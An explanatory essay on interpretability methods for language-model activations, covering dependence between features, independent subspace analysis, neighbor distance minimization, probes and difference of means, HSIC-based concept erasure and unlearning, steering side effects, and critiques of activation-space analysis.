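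Words that belong to both topics contribute heavily to these averages. For "ribose", a sugar in RNA, u²v² is 3,756 on the DNA and chemistry components. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, this word alone would raise the average by 0.075.

Oyama and colleagues tested whether the measure reflects meaning by giving GPT-4o mini the top five words of a component, along with the top words of the component most dependent on it and of one from the least dependent 30%. GPT-4o mini judged the most dependent component closer in meaning to the first in 69% of comparisons, and the less dependent one closer in 27%. When the fifth most dependent component replaced the most dependent one, the figures were 56.5% and 40.5%.

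Some of this dependence could come from ordinary correlations between the true features. French text and French names, for example, have a correlation of 0.47. If we rescale their strengths, u and v, to mean 0 and variance 1, the average of u²v² is 9.1. FastICA's formula for keeping read-outs uncorrelated removes the correlation but lowers this average only to 6.7. It also mixes the features, because each read-out is now proportional to its own feature's rescaled strength minus about a quarter of the other's.

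These results are for word embeddings, so they do not show how dependent the components would be in running text. The HSIC measurements for *Rectified LpJEPA* do not show this either, because they come from image models.

### Dependence from overlapping read-outs

Two read-outs can be dependent even when the underlying features are independent. Suppose the cat and happy features from the earlier example have independent strengths c and h, each with variance 1. Projecting the activation onto the two feature directions gives c + 0.6h and 0.6c + h, which have a correlation of 0.88. Better read-out vectors would recover c and h exactly.

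A network in superposition has no exact linear read-outs like these, so some overlap always remains. In the example with 10,000 independent features in 1,000 dimensions, the average of u²v² was about 1.10 even for random perpendicular directions. A value of 1.1 is therefore weak evidence that two features are related. Overlap alone is unlikely to explain the word embeddings, where the average reaches 2 for a few pairs with related meanings but stays close to 1 for others.

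The entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can also be dependent because of how it encodes activations. Entries cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them for a quantity that can be positive or negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes such pairs among entries that are active on many tokens. The two entries have opposite directions and together reconstruct a single direction. If the quantity is Gaussian with mean 0, its positive and negative parts have a correlation of −0.47, even though they represent only one feature.

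In *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, Clarke describes clusters of SAE entries in GPT-2 Small that tend to fire together. One cluster represents the position within a web address. The clusters are smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, which Clarke takes as a sign that they occur mainly in small SAEs with coarse features. However, wider SAEs are also more prone to absorption, which can make entries less dependent than the features they replace, so the network's own features may still be dependent.

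Shuffling the strengths from an SAE could help separate the two sources of dependence. One could shuffle each entry's values among the inputs, then rebuild the activations. The shuffled strengths are independent, so any dependence between read-outs of the rebuilt activations must come from overlap. The test would still rely on the SAE's directions being roughly right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that in a trained network, researchers first have to guess what the features are and then estimate their directions. Errors in both steps affect every measurement of dependence between features.

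### How networks arrange related features

In a trained network, dependence in the data and overlap between directions often go together. Prieto and colleagues showed this with small autoencoders like the ones Elhage and colleagues used. They trained them on 1.6 million chunks of encyclopedia text, with the presence or absence of 10,000 common words as the features. The true features were therefore known and had realistic correlations. The network estimates the presence of word i as

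ReLU(‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ),

where fⱼ is 1 if word j is present and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all the other words. If the words were independent, the sum would be noise, and the network would do best to keep the dot products small. But "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive dot product between their directions can improve the estimate.

This arrangement also needs smaller weights. If 10,000 features all have directions of length 1, the squared lengths add up to 10,000. For the best linear compression into 1,000 dimensions, which uses the correlations between features, the sum is only 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors placing related features close together. The words clustered by meaning with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.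 The months formed a circle, with seasonal words near the months they occur with.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) shows that correlations in the inputs can strongly determine the arrangement of feature directions. For each type of input, the researchers trained ten networks that stored 90 classes in 30 dimensions, and compared the cosines between class directions across networks. The average correlation between networks' cosines was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.80 when they had global correlations.

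When related features have directions that are close together, their read-outs are even more dependent than the features themselves. If the directions for French text and French names have a cosine of 0.2, projecting onto them raises the correlation from 0.47 to 0.73. But this closeness also suggests a way to find related features, because they should lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

Similar SAE directions show some signs of lying in a space with fewer dimensions than there are directions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) groups similar directions into clusters and counts the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each cluster's variance. The median cluster had 2.18 directions per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.67 in Mistral-7B. Because of the 80% cutoff, even perpendicular directions would give a ratio between 1.25 and 1.5, so the evidence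 is fairly strong for GPT-2 and weaker for Mistral.

### Independent groups

Even in superposition, groups of features can be independent of each other if each group has its own subspace, although the features within a group are not independent.

*Independent subspace analysis*, which Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer proposed in 2000, extends ICA to such groups. It whitens the data, looks for a rotation, and divides the read-outs into groups of a fixed size. For each group it computes the length

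e = √(u₁² + … + u_k²),

where u₁, …, u_k are the read-outs in the group. One version minimizes the average of e₁ + … + e_S over the data, where S is the number of groups. If every group contains one read-out, e is just |u|, and this becomes the version of ICA that assumes a Laplace distribution. Rotating the directions within a group leaves e unchanged, so the method finds each group's subspace but no particular directions inside it.

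Sometimes no choice of directions gives independent coordinates. Suppose a network represents an angle θ by the point (√2 cos θ, √2 sin θ), and all angles are equally likely. The two coordinates, u and v, are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If they were independent, the average of u²v² would be 1, but it is 0.5 at every rotation. ICA would therefore return an arbitrary pair of directions.

### The days of the week

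*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for features that need more than one dimension. It calls a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet one of two conditions. The feature is *separable* if the parts are independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be. It is a *mixture* if some of its points lie in a lower-dimensional space, such as a line, and the rest lie outside it. An example of a mixture is a set of dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis and only one is active at a time.

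Real data rarely meets either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close it comes. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between a and b at any rotation:

S(f) = min I(a; b).

The separability index of a two-dimensional feature is based on mutual information, calculated at 1,000 angles from the share of points in each cell of a 40 × 40 grid. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A high separability index and a low mixture index suggest that the feature is irreducible.

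To find candidates, they clustered SAE directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations using one cluster at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction. One cluster in GPT-2 contained the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle. Its separability index was 0.95 bits, so no rotation came close to making the two coordinates independent. The grid method overestimates mutual information on finite samples, but with 10,000 points the error would be only about 0.1 bits. The cluster's mixture index was 0.475. When they ranked 1,000 clusters by a combination of the two measures, the days came 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th.

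Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use such circles in calculations. For the question of which day comes two days after Monday, replacing Monday's point on the circle with another day's changed the answer. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation.

Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they are unsure whether such features are rare or their method misses them. According to the appendix to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they inspected about 500 of the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by hand, and the cluster for the days of the week appears only at medium similarity thresholds. The search therefore depends on choosing the threshold well.

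They also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation toward Tuesday, which suggested a continuous circle of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on three models and found seven separate states instead. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving an early activation around the circle at a constant speed changed the model's output little near each day and rapidly in between. Adding a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighboring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. In ordinary text, the activations formed seven clusters with few between them.

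The days of the week are seven separate states, which changes the result of the reducibility test. If the days are equally likely points on a circle, a line through any two contains 29% of the probability, so by the strict definition the feature is a mixture and therefore reducible. But the days are still strongly dependent, because a single word can name only one of them, and a method that looks for independent parts should keep them together.

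The clock times in the same experiment varied mainly along one direction, at 88° to the plane of the days. This is only weak evidence that separate groups have perpendicular subspaces, because a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would be about as close to perpendicular. It also does not show that times and days are independent in real text, because Gupta and colleagues combined every time with every day.

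### Neighbor distance minimization

In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2025) look for independent groups of features throughout an activation. They assume that features in different groups are independent, while features in the same group are mutually exclusive. For example, the previous word in a text can be "the" or "under" but not both. Features that never occur together don't interfere with each other, so a network can store many of them in a few dimensions. Pairwise measures barely detect this exclusion when features are rare, but it visibly affects the shape of the data.

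Suppose three mutually exclusive features lie in the xy plane, and a separate, independent group uses the z axis. Within the xy plane, every activation lies on one of three lines, so each point has close neighbors. The xz plane combines parts of both groups, so the points spread across it. With 10,000 points, the average distance to the nearest neighbor is about 0.00005 along lines with a total length of 1, but about 0.005 in a square with sides of length 1.

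*Neighbor distance minimization* (NDM) uses this difference. It rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix R and divides the new coordinates into subspaces. It then finds each activation's nearest neighbor in each subspace and adjusts R to minimize the average distance to these neighbors. It needs no labels or knowledge of the features.

Huang and Hahn connect this to total correlation between whole subspaces instead of single read-outs. As in ICA, minimizing total correlation over rotations means minimizing the sum of the subspaces' separate entropies. A standard estimate of entropy uses the logarithm of each point's distance to its nearest neighbor, so closer neighbors mean lower entropy. Reducing these distances should therefore make the subspaces more independent.

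But NDM minimizes the distances, not their logarithms. For subspaces of equal size, this lowers an upper limit on the estimated total correlation, but total correlation itself may not fall. Huang and Hahn also leave out the number of dimensions, which multiplies the average logarithm in the full entropy formula and matters when subspaces differ in size. They call the connection heuristic and report that adding the logarithm did not help in early experiments.

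They also suggest that each group corresponds to one irreducible feature, as Engels and colleagues define it. By that definition, however, mutually exclusive features form a reducible mixture, because whenever one is active the activation lies on that feature's own line. An NDM group is better understood as a set of features that independence alone cannot separate.

### How large should each subspace be?

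NDM starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges those that remain strongly dependent. To measure this, it estimates mutual information with the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. For each of N activations, the estimator finds the distance that just includes its k nearest neighbors when both subspaces have to match. It then counts how many activations lie within that distance in each subspace alone. If these counts are n₁ and n₂, the mutual information is roughly the average of

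log(kN/(n₁n₂)).

With N = 10,000 and k = 10, counts of about 316 in each subspace give zero bits, as expected under independence. Counts of 100 give 3.3 bits, because activations that are close in one subspace are then unusually likely to be close in the other. This approach doesn't need a grid, which would have far too many cells in 32 dimensions.

Huang and Hahn divide the estimate by the total number of dimensions in the two subspaces and merge the pair if the result exceeds a threshold. They repeat this until no pair exceeds it. In their best setting for GPT-2, the threshold was 0.04 per dimension. If the estimates are in natural units, as is usual for this estimator, two 32-dimensional subspaces can share up to 2.56 units, or 3.7 bits, without being merged. The loaded coins shared only 0.19 bits, so the final subspaces can still be quite dependent.

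Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20. In each group, one feature, chosen at random each time, was active 75% of the time with a strength between 0 and 1, and none otherwise. After training, the network stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces. NDM started with six two-dimensional subspaces and merged them into two six-dimensional ones, each containing almost exactly one group.

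It also found the right number and sizes of subspaces for four groups in 12 dimensions. In that case, the estimated mutual information per dimension was about 0.5 between subspaces that belonged together and below 0.03 between all others. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 in 64, the results were close but not perfect, because some subspaces got stuck in local minima.

In the first toy network, both groups were active together on 56% of inputs, so training strongly favored keeping their subspaces perpendicular. When Huang and Hahn made each group active on only 25% of inputs, the two were active together on just 6%, and their subspaces were no longer fully perpendicular. Most tokens don't name a day, so a group of features for days would be active even less often. NDM should therefore work best for information that is present at almost every token.

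### Tests on GPT-2

The subspaces that NDM found in GPT-2 Small fit this expectation. In the fifth layer, it divided the 768 dimensions into 11 subspaces. One mainly contained the previous token, one the position in the text, one the topic and one whether the current token had appeared before. Two had no clear interpretation. The other five represented the last few tokens in slightly different ways, and they can't be independent of each other because they contain much of the same information.

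To test the subspaces more objectively, Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which other researchers had worked out how GPT-2 finds the answer. In one, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the other, it completes a sentence about a war that began in 1732 by giving a later year for the war's end. They changed one piece of information in the prompt, such as the order of the names, and copied the resulting activation into the original run, one subspace at a time. If a single subspace contains the information, only copying that subspace should affect the output.

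They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the effect of subspace i and S is the number of subspaces. It is 0 if all the effects are equal, and (S − 1)/S if only one subspace has an effect. In the test with years, one of 13 subspaces lowered the probability of a correct answer by 30 percentage points and the next by only 5, which gave a coefficient of 0.72.

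A large subspace can have a large effect just because it contains a lot of information, so Huang and Hahn also divided the effects by each subspace's number of dimensions and, separately, by its variance. Averaged over the five tests and the three versions of the effect, NDM scored 0.71. Subspaces built from clusters of SAE directions scored 0.56, the better of two variants of principal component analysis scored 0.38, and random subspaces scored 0.21. The table compares NDM with the SAE clusters.

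| Changed information | NDM | SAE clusters | NDM, per dimension | SAE clusters, per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Starting year | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

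In layer 8, the SAE clusters did better on both tests before the scores were divided by size. Much of NDM's lead therefore depends on the seemingly reasonable view that a good subspace should be small as well as effective.

The score of 0.71 is also the highest from 24 settings that Huang and Hahn compared on these same tests, so it is probably somewhat too high. The lowest score was 0.52 and the median was 0.63. Huang and Hahn chose the SAE clusters in the same way, and 22 of the 24 NDM settings still scored above the best SAE result. The choice of text mattered more, as the best setting's score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they collected activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data, instead of the more varied MiniPile.

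These tests show that NDM often puts one kind of information in one subspace. The estimated mutual information between the subspaces fell substantially during training, but the tests do not show that the subspaces are independent.

### Memory and context in larger models

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B. Researchers have mapped these models' mechanisms in less detail, so Huang and Hahn used prompts in which two sources of information conflict. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then ask the model to complete a sentence about Planck's prize. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Qwen originally copied the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

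They replaced Planck's name with an invented one throughout the prompt to disrupt recall. In a second prompt, they replaced only the first occurrence to disrupt copying, so that the final sentence no longer matched the earlier statement. They then copied the activations from each altered prompt into the original run, one subspace at a time.

In Qwen, one 256-dimensional subspace affected only recall. Replacing its values with those from the first kind of altered prompt made the model always choose the prompt's answer, while using values from the second kind left the rate of recalled answers unchanged. A 64-dimensional subspace affected mainly copying. In Gemma, NDM also found subspaces that strongly affected one process but hardly affected the other. With random subspaces or principal components, the two effects tended to rise and fall together. Huang and Hahn again reported the best of several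 settings. They caution that the subspaces may help direct information without containing the knowledge itself.

Simply dividing Qwen's original coordinates into blocks already produced many nearly independent subspaces. This was surprising because the coordinates of the residual stream can be changed without altering what a model computes. The result suggests that training can favor particular coordinates anyway, and that researchers should compare NDM with the original coordinates as well as with random ones.

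NDM cannot yet separate small groups. In GPT-2 it starts with 32-dimensional subspaces, so it can find at most 24 subspaces, and a feature such as sentiment that needs only one or two dimensions has to share a subspace with others. It also requires the subspaces to be perpendicular, while Engels and colleagues expect networks to store far more multi-dimensional features than could all be perpendicular. NDM does not find feature directions within the subspaces, but Huang and Hahn expect that training an SAE with a single active entry inside each subspace could find them, since features in the same group should never be active together.

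## How does this compare with finding the direction of a known concept?

Neighbor distance minimization, like ICA and the SAE, finds subspaces or directions first, and people then have to work out what they mean. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead find its direction by collecting texts with and without the concept and comparing their activations.

### Probes and class means

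The simplest method is the *difference of means*, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation on texts with the concept and μ₀ the average on texts without it. A *linear probe* is a vector a, fitted so that the read-out a·x predicts the label y (1 or 0). Most probes use logistic regression, but least squares gives a simple formula, a ∝ Σ⁻¹δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.

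The vector δ estimates a feature's direction, while the probe is used to measure the feature's strength. In the earlier example, the cat feature has the direction (1, 0) and the happy feature (0.6, 0.8). Suppose we label texts by whether they are about cats, and happiness is independent of the label. The happy feature then contributes equally to both class means and cancels when we subtract them, so δ points along (1, 0), the cat feature's direction. If the two strengths are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the probe points along (1, −0.75). This is perpendicular to the happy feature's direction, so the probe measures the cat feature's strength without interference.

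The difference of means is less accurate when concepts are correlated. French names appear in half of the French passages and 2.6% of the others. If French text and French names both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions w_F and w_N, the difference of means is δ = w_F + 0.47w_N, which is 25° away from w_F. Adding δ to an activation also adds some of the French-name feature. The least-squares probe returns w_F exactly, but only because some passages have one feature without the other.

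In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much such correlations matter. They generated 382,884 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and controlled the correlation between pairs of values such as "positive" and "science". On activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, probes matched the concepts much better than the best single entry of any SAE. The probes' results stayed fairly steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then got worse. Most SAE entries responded to only one concept, but capturing a concept well typically took ten or more entries. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance.

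### Maximizing dependence on a label

The difference of means can also be derived from HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence. Instead of minimizing HSIC between two read-outs, we maximize it between one read-out, a·x, and the label y. With the linear kernels uu′ and yy′, HSIC is the squared covariance. If a share p of the texts has the concept, the average activation is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, so

cov(x, y) = pμ₁ − p[pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀] = p(1 − p)δ,

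and therefore

HSIC(a·x, y) = p²(1 − p)²(a·δ)².

For a unit vector a, |a·δ| is largest when a points along δ or directly opposite, so the direction with the greatest linear HSIC is the difference of means. Another kernel on the label would give the same direction, because for a yes/no label the kernel changes only the constant in front.

We get the difference of means because we fix the length of a. If we fix the variance of the read-out instead, we maximize the squared correlation, and the answer is Σ⁻¹δ, the least-squares probe. Whitening the activations first has the same effect.

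Barshan, Ghodsi and colleagues (2010), in *Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, solve the problem for several directions and any kind of label. If the columns of X are the n recorded activations and L is the table of similarities between labels, the best directions are the top eigenvectors of

XHLHXᵀ,

where H is the same centering matrix as before. If every text counts as similar only to itself, L is the identity matrix and the method becomes ordinary principal component analysis. For a yes/no label with a linear kernel, the matrix is a multiple of δδᵀ, so δ is the only direction it can find. With one label for each day of the week it can find up to six directions, but if the seven class means lie on a circle, it returns just the plane of that circle. *Covariance Supervised Principal Component Analysis* (2025) points out that this objective has no term for the variance of the projected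 data. This is also why the difference of means, unlike the probe, makes no correction for correlated features.

### What nonlinear kernels add, and what they cost

*Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (Song, Smola and colleagues, 2007) shows that for yes/no labels, maximizing HSIC amounts to maximizing a distance between the two classes' distributions. With a linear kernel, this distance depends only on the classes' averages, while with a Gaussian kernel it depends on their whole distributions.

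In the coin example, suppose the label records whether the two coins agree. The activation (y₁, y₂) is (±√2, 0) when they agree and (0, ±√2) when they differ. Both class means are zero, so δ is zero and no linear probe can separate the classes. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, HSIC with the label is 0.048 for the read-out y₁ and zero for s₁, so a search would settle on y₁ or y₂, which score equally well. Song and colleagues tested a similar pattern hidden among 20 coordinates of noise. Their method, which starts with all the coordinates and removes the least useful ones, found the two relevant coordinates even in small samples, while methods that scored each coordinate separately failed.

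A direction found this way is harder to use. Large positive and large negative values of y₁ both mean that the coins agree, so there is no single correct way to shift an activation along this direction. Adding (√2, 0) to the activation (0, √2) gives (√2, √2), which matches neither class.

The search is also harder. With a nonlinear kernel, there is generally no formula for the best direction. *Spectral Non-Convex Optimization for Dimension Reduction with Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019) treats the task as a non-convex problem, in which a search can stop at a local maximum. Barshan and colleagues' kernel version has an exact solution, but it needs an n × n table, and its components are nonlinear functions of the activation rather than directions in activation space.

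Even a search that finds the true maximum of HSIC can leave out relevant information. *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection* (Liu and Ruan, 2024) proves this for a wide range of kernels. Its counterexample has two measurements, each +1 or −1, that predict a balanced ±1 label with independent errors. Suppose the first is right 90% of the time and the second 80%. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1 on the measurements and a linear kernel on the label, HSIC is 0.28 for the first measurement alone and 0.25 for both together, so maximizing HSIC discards the second. But the second is informative, because when the first is positive, the chance of a positive label is 97% if the second agrees and 69% if it doesn't. More data would not help, because these are the exact values. The paper studies the choice of coordinates, but a search that has to decide how many directions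 a concept needs could plausibly make the same mistake.

### Erasing a concept

The reverse task is to remove a concept from the activations, so that nothing can read it from them. *LEACE*, a method that Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this for linear read-outs while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes/no label it replaces x with

x − δ · [a·(x − μ)]/(a·δ), where a = Σ⁻¹δ

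and μ is the average activation. So it reads the concept with the probe and subtracts it along the difference of means. In the cat example this leaves (0.6h, 0.8h), plus a constant, where h is the happy-strength. Simply projecting out the direction (1, 0) would also remove the cat feature, but it would leave (0, 0.8h) and so damage the happy feature.

After this step the class means are equal, so the label has zero covariance with every read-out, but the activations can still depend on the label. If we erase "French text" from the earlier example, only the French-name direction remains, with strength s_N − 0.47s_F, where s_N and s_F are each 1 or 0. Apart from a constant, this strength is 0.53 or −0.47 in French passages and 1 or 0 in the others. The two groups have the same average, but the individual values reveal exactly which passages are French. Real activations contain many other features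 that would blur these values, but a nonlinear classifier could still recover some of the concept.

Methods that minimize HSIC with a Gaussian kernel try to remove this remaining dependence too. Recent ones retrain the network instead of editing its activations. *H-SPLID* (Miklautz, Shi et al., 2025) trains an image classifier to split its last internal representation into a part it uses and a part it doesn't use. One HSIC penalty reduces the used part's dependence on the image, and another reduces the unused part's dependence on the label. On photographs of four kinds of animal, with small changes to the background designed to fool the classifier, accuracy was 57.5%, compared with 43.0% for the best alternative and 34.4% for ordinary training. On unaltered photographs, it was about 98%, the same as for ordinary training.

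HSIC accounts for only part of the method's accuracy. The method also has terms that pull images of the same class together in the used part and all images together in the ignored part. Accuracy was 43.7% with only those terms, 42.7% with only the HSIC terms, and 57.1% with both. Miklautz and colleagues note that their method cannot separate an animal from its background if the animal always appears against the same one.

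The most relevant test for language comes from Shkabrii and colleagues, who reduce HSIC between a language model's final activation and the next token. They taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to make it forget 256 of the occupations. Their method brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance and kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. RMU, a widely used method that pushes all the targeted activations toward one random vector, also made the model forget the occupations, but it lowered accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the HSIC method lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6% (guessing gives 25%), while the general knowledge score fell by only 0.2 points.

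They also prove that the model's accuracy on the forgotten text exceeds chance by at most C√HSIC. The factor C depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change between nearby activations, so a low HSIC guarantees little if C is large. In their experiments, C never grew enough to cancel the fall in HSIC. They also trained linear probes on every layer to check for remaining traces of the text, and the probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens than they did after any other method. A nonlinear probe would have been a better test, since the main reason to use HSIC is to remove nonlinear dependence.

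*Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (2024) looks for several subspaces, maximizing HSIC between each subspace and its own label and, at the same time, minimizing HSIC between the subspaces. For activations, this could help with concepts that overlap, although it cannot make correlated concepts independent without distorting at least one of them.

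### Can separate directions be changed separately?

Researchers often want to *steer* a model, which means changing its behavior by adding a direction to its activations. ICA's good scores on targeted probe perturbation do not show that its directions are suitable for steering, because that benchmark measures the effect on classifiers, not on the model's output. Mueller and colleagues came closer to testing the effect on output. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they picked the SAE entry with the greatest estimated influence on that value, set it to five times its usual maximum, and used probes on the model's last layer to see what changed.

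Selectivity here is the size of the intended change divided by the sum of the changes in all the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 across SAEs, so the side effects together typically outweighed the intended effect, though each side effect was usually smaller than the intended one. A few entries scored much higher, up to 2.74. The results were similar whether the two chosen concept values had a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 in the SAE's training data, so statistical dependence between the concepts cannot be the main cause of the side effects.

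When Mueller and colleagues changed two entries together, the effects were almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They take this as evidence that the entries act on separate subspaces. But effects would also add up if the later layers responded roughly linearly, whatever the angle between the directions, so I think the result is weak evidence about geometry. It is still useful for predicting side effects. The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts, and setting an entry to five times its maximum may push the model well outside its normal range.

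Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce side effects by making the directions closer to perpendicular. Adding t times the direction wᵢ to an activation changes the read-out along wⱼ by t(wᵢ·wⱼ), so smaller dot products mean less interference. They took an SAE with 65,536 entries for the middle of Gemma 2 2B, trained it further with a penalty on the squared dot products, then fine-tuned the model around it on math problems.

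In 3,960 tests, the researchers replaced the entry for one male first name with the entry for another while the model solved a word problem. The new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without one. Accuracy on the math stayed about the same, but this is a fairly easy test because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's name. Two other measures of interference were also slightly better with the strongest penalty than with none, but they were worse with weaker penalties than with none. In one case, the researchers replaced the entry for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model solved the problem correctly for a character called Aquaman.

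The penalty can remove the extra alignment that training produces, but not the interference that comes from superposition itself. With 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the squared dot products of a direction with all the others must add up to at least 27.4 on average, and random directions are already close to that minimum, at 28.4. Miller and colleagues also retrained the model, so their results show that a network can learn to work with more separable directions, but don't show that existing networks already have them.

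Even if two directions are perpendicular and their features vary independently, later layers may still combine the features. For example, a network might compute the tone of its reply from both the language and the topic of a text, so changing either would change the tone.

### Features of the data or of the model?

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation Space Interpretability May Be Doomed*, argue more generally against choosing directions from the activations of a single layer. They expect such methods to find features of the activations, which describe how the data is distributed, instead of features of the model, which its later computations use. Their first example is a network with two inputs that always lie on a complicated curve. If the network treats the inputs as unrelated, it doesn't use the curve, but an analysis of its activations will still find it. Heap and colleagues'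 random networks fit this concern, because their SAE entries often had clear descriptions although the networks had learned nothing. Labels don't remove the concern, because a probe can detect a concept that the network carries but doesn't use.

Another of their examples concerns independence. A layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four entries will learn one entry for each combination, because then only one has to be active at a time. If color and shape vary independently, this is the same problem as the two coins, and ICA recovers both. But if the later layers instead used "blue square" as a single unit, the activations could be exactly the same. ICA would then still return color and shape, which would now be wrong. No criterion based only on the distribution of the activations can distinguish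 these two networks.

In a third example, ten neurons together approximate the function x², and the next layer reads only one direction in their ten-dimensional space. Nothing in the activations distinguishes this direction from the others. One commenter tried the example and found the direction immediately by using the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each neuron. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that gradients contain information that activations lack. They recommend using gradients, activations from several layers or the network's weights, though they doubt that any current method solves all of their examples.

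Several commenters thought the title too strong. One argued that it is useful to know that a model represents "red" and "square" at all, even if it combines them differently from the directions we find. This seems right for many purposes, such as monitoring whether a model has recognized something. Others suggested testing each direction by changing it and checking whether the output changes as expected. The response was that such tests provide some evidence, but a direction merely close to a real feature would also pass. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument is not conclusive.

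*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows another way interventions can mislead. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is +1 or −1 depending on the concept, but has no effect on later layers. A second coordinate is always 0 on real inputs, but would change the output if it were nonzero. The direction (1, 1)/√2 mixes the two, and its read-out tracks the concept perfectly. If we replace the read-out of an input without the concept by that of an input with it, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes too. The direction therefore seems both to represent the concept and to control the behavior, but the network never uses it to control the behavior on real inputs. Changing the coordinates one at a time would expose the mistake, because the first has no effect on the output and the second never varies with the concept.
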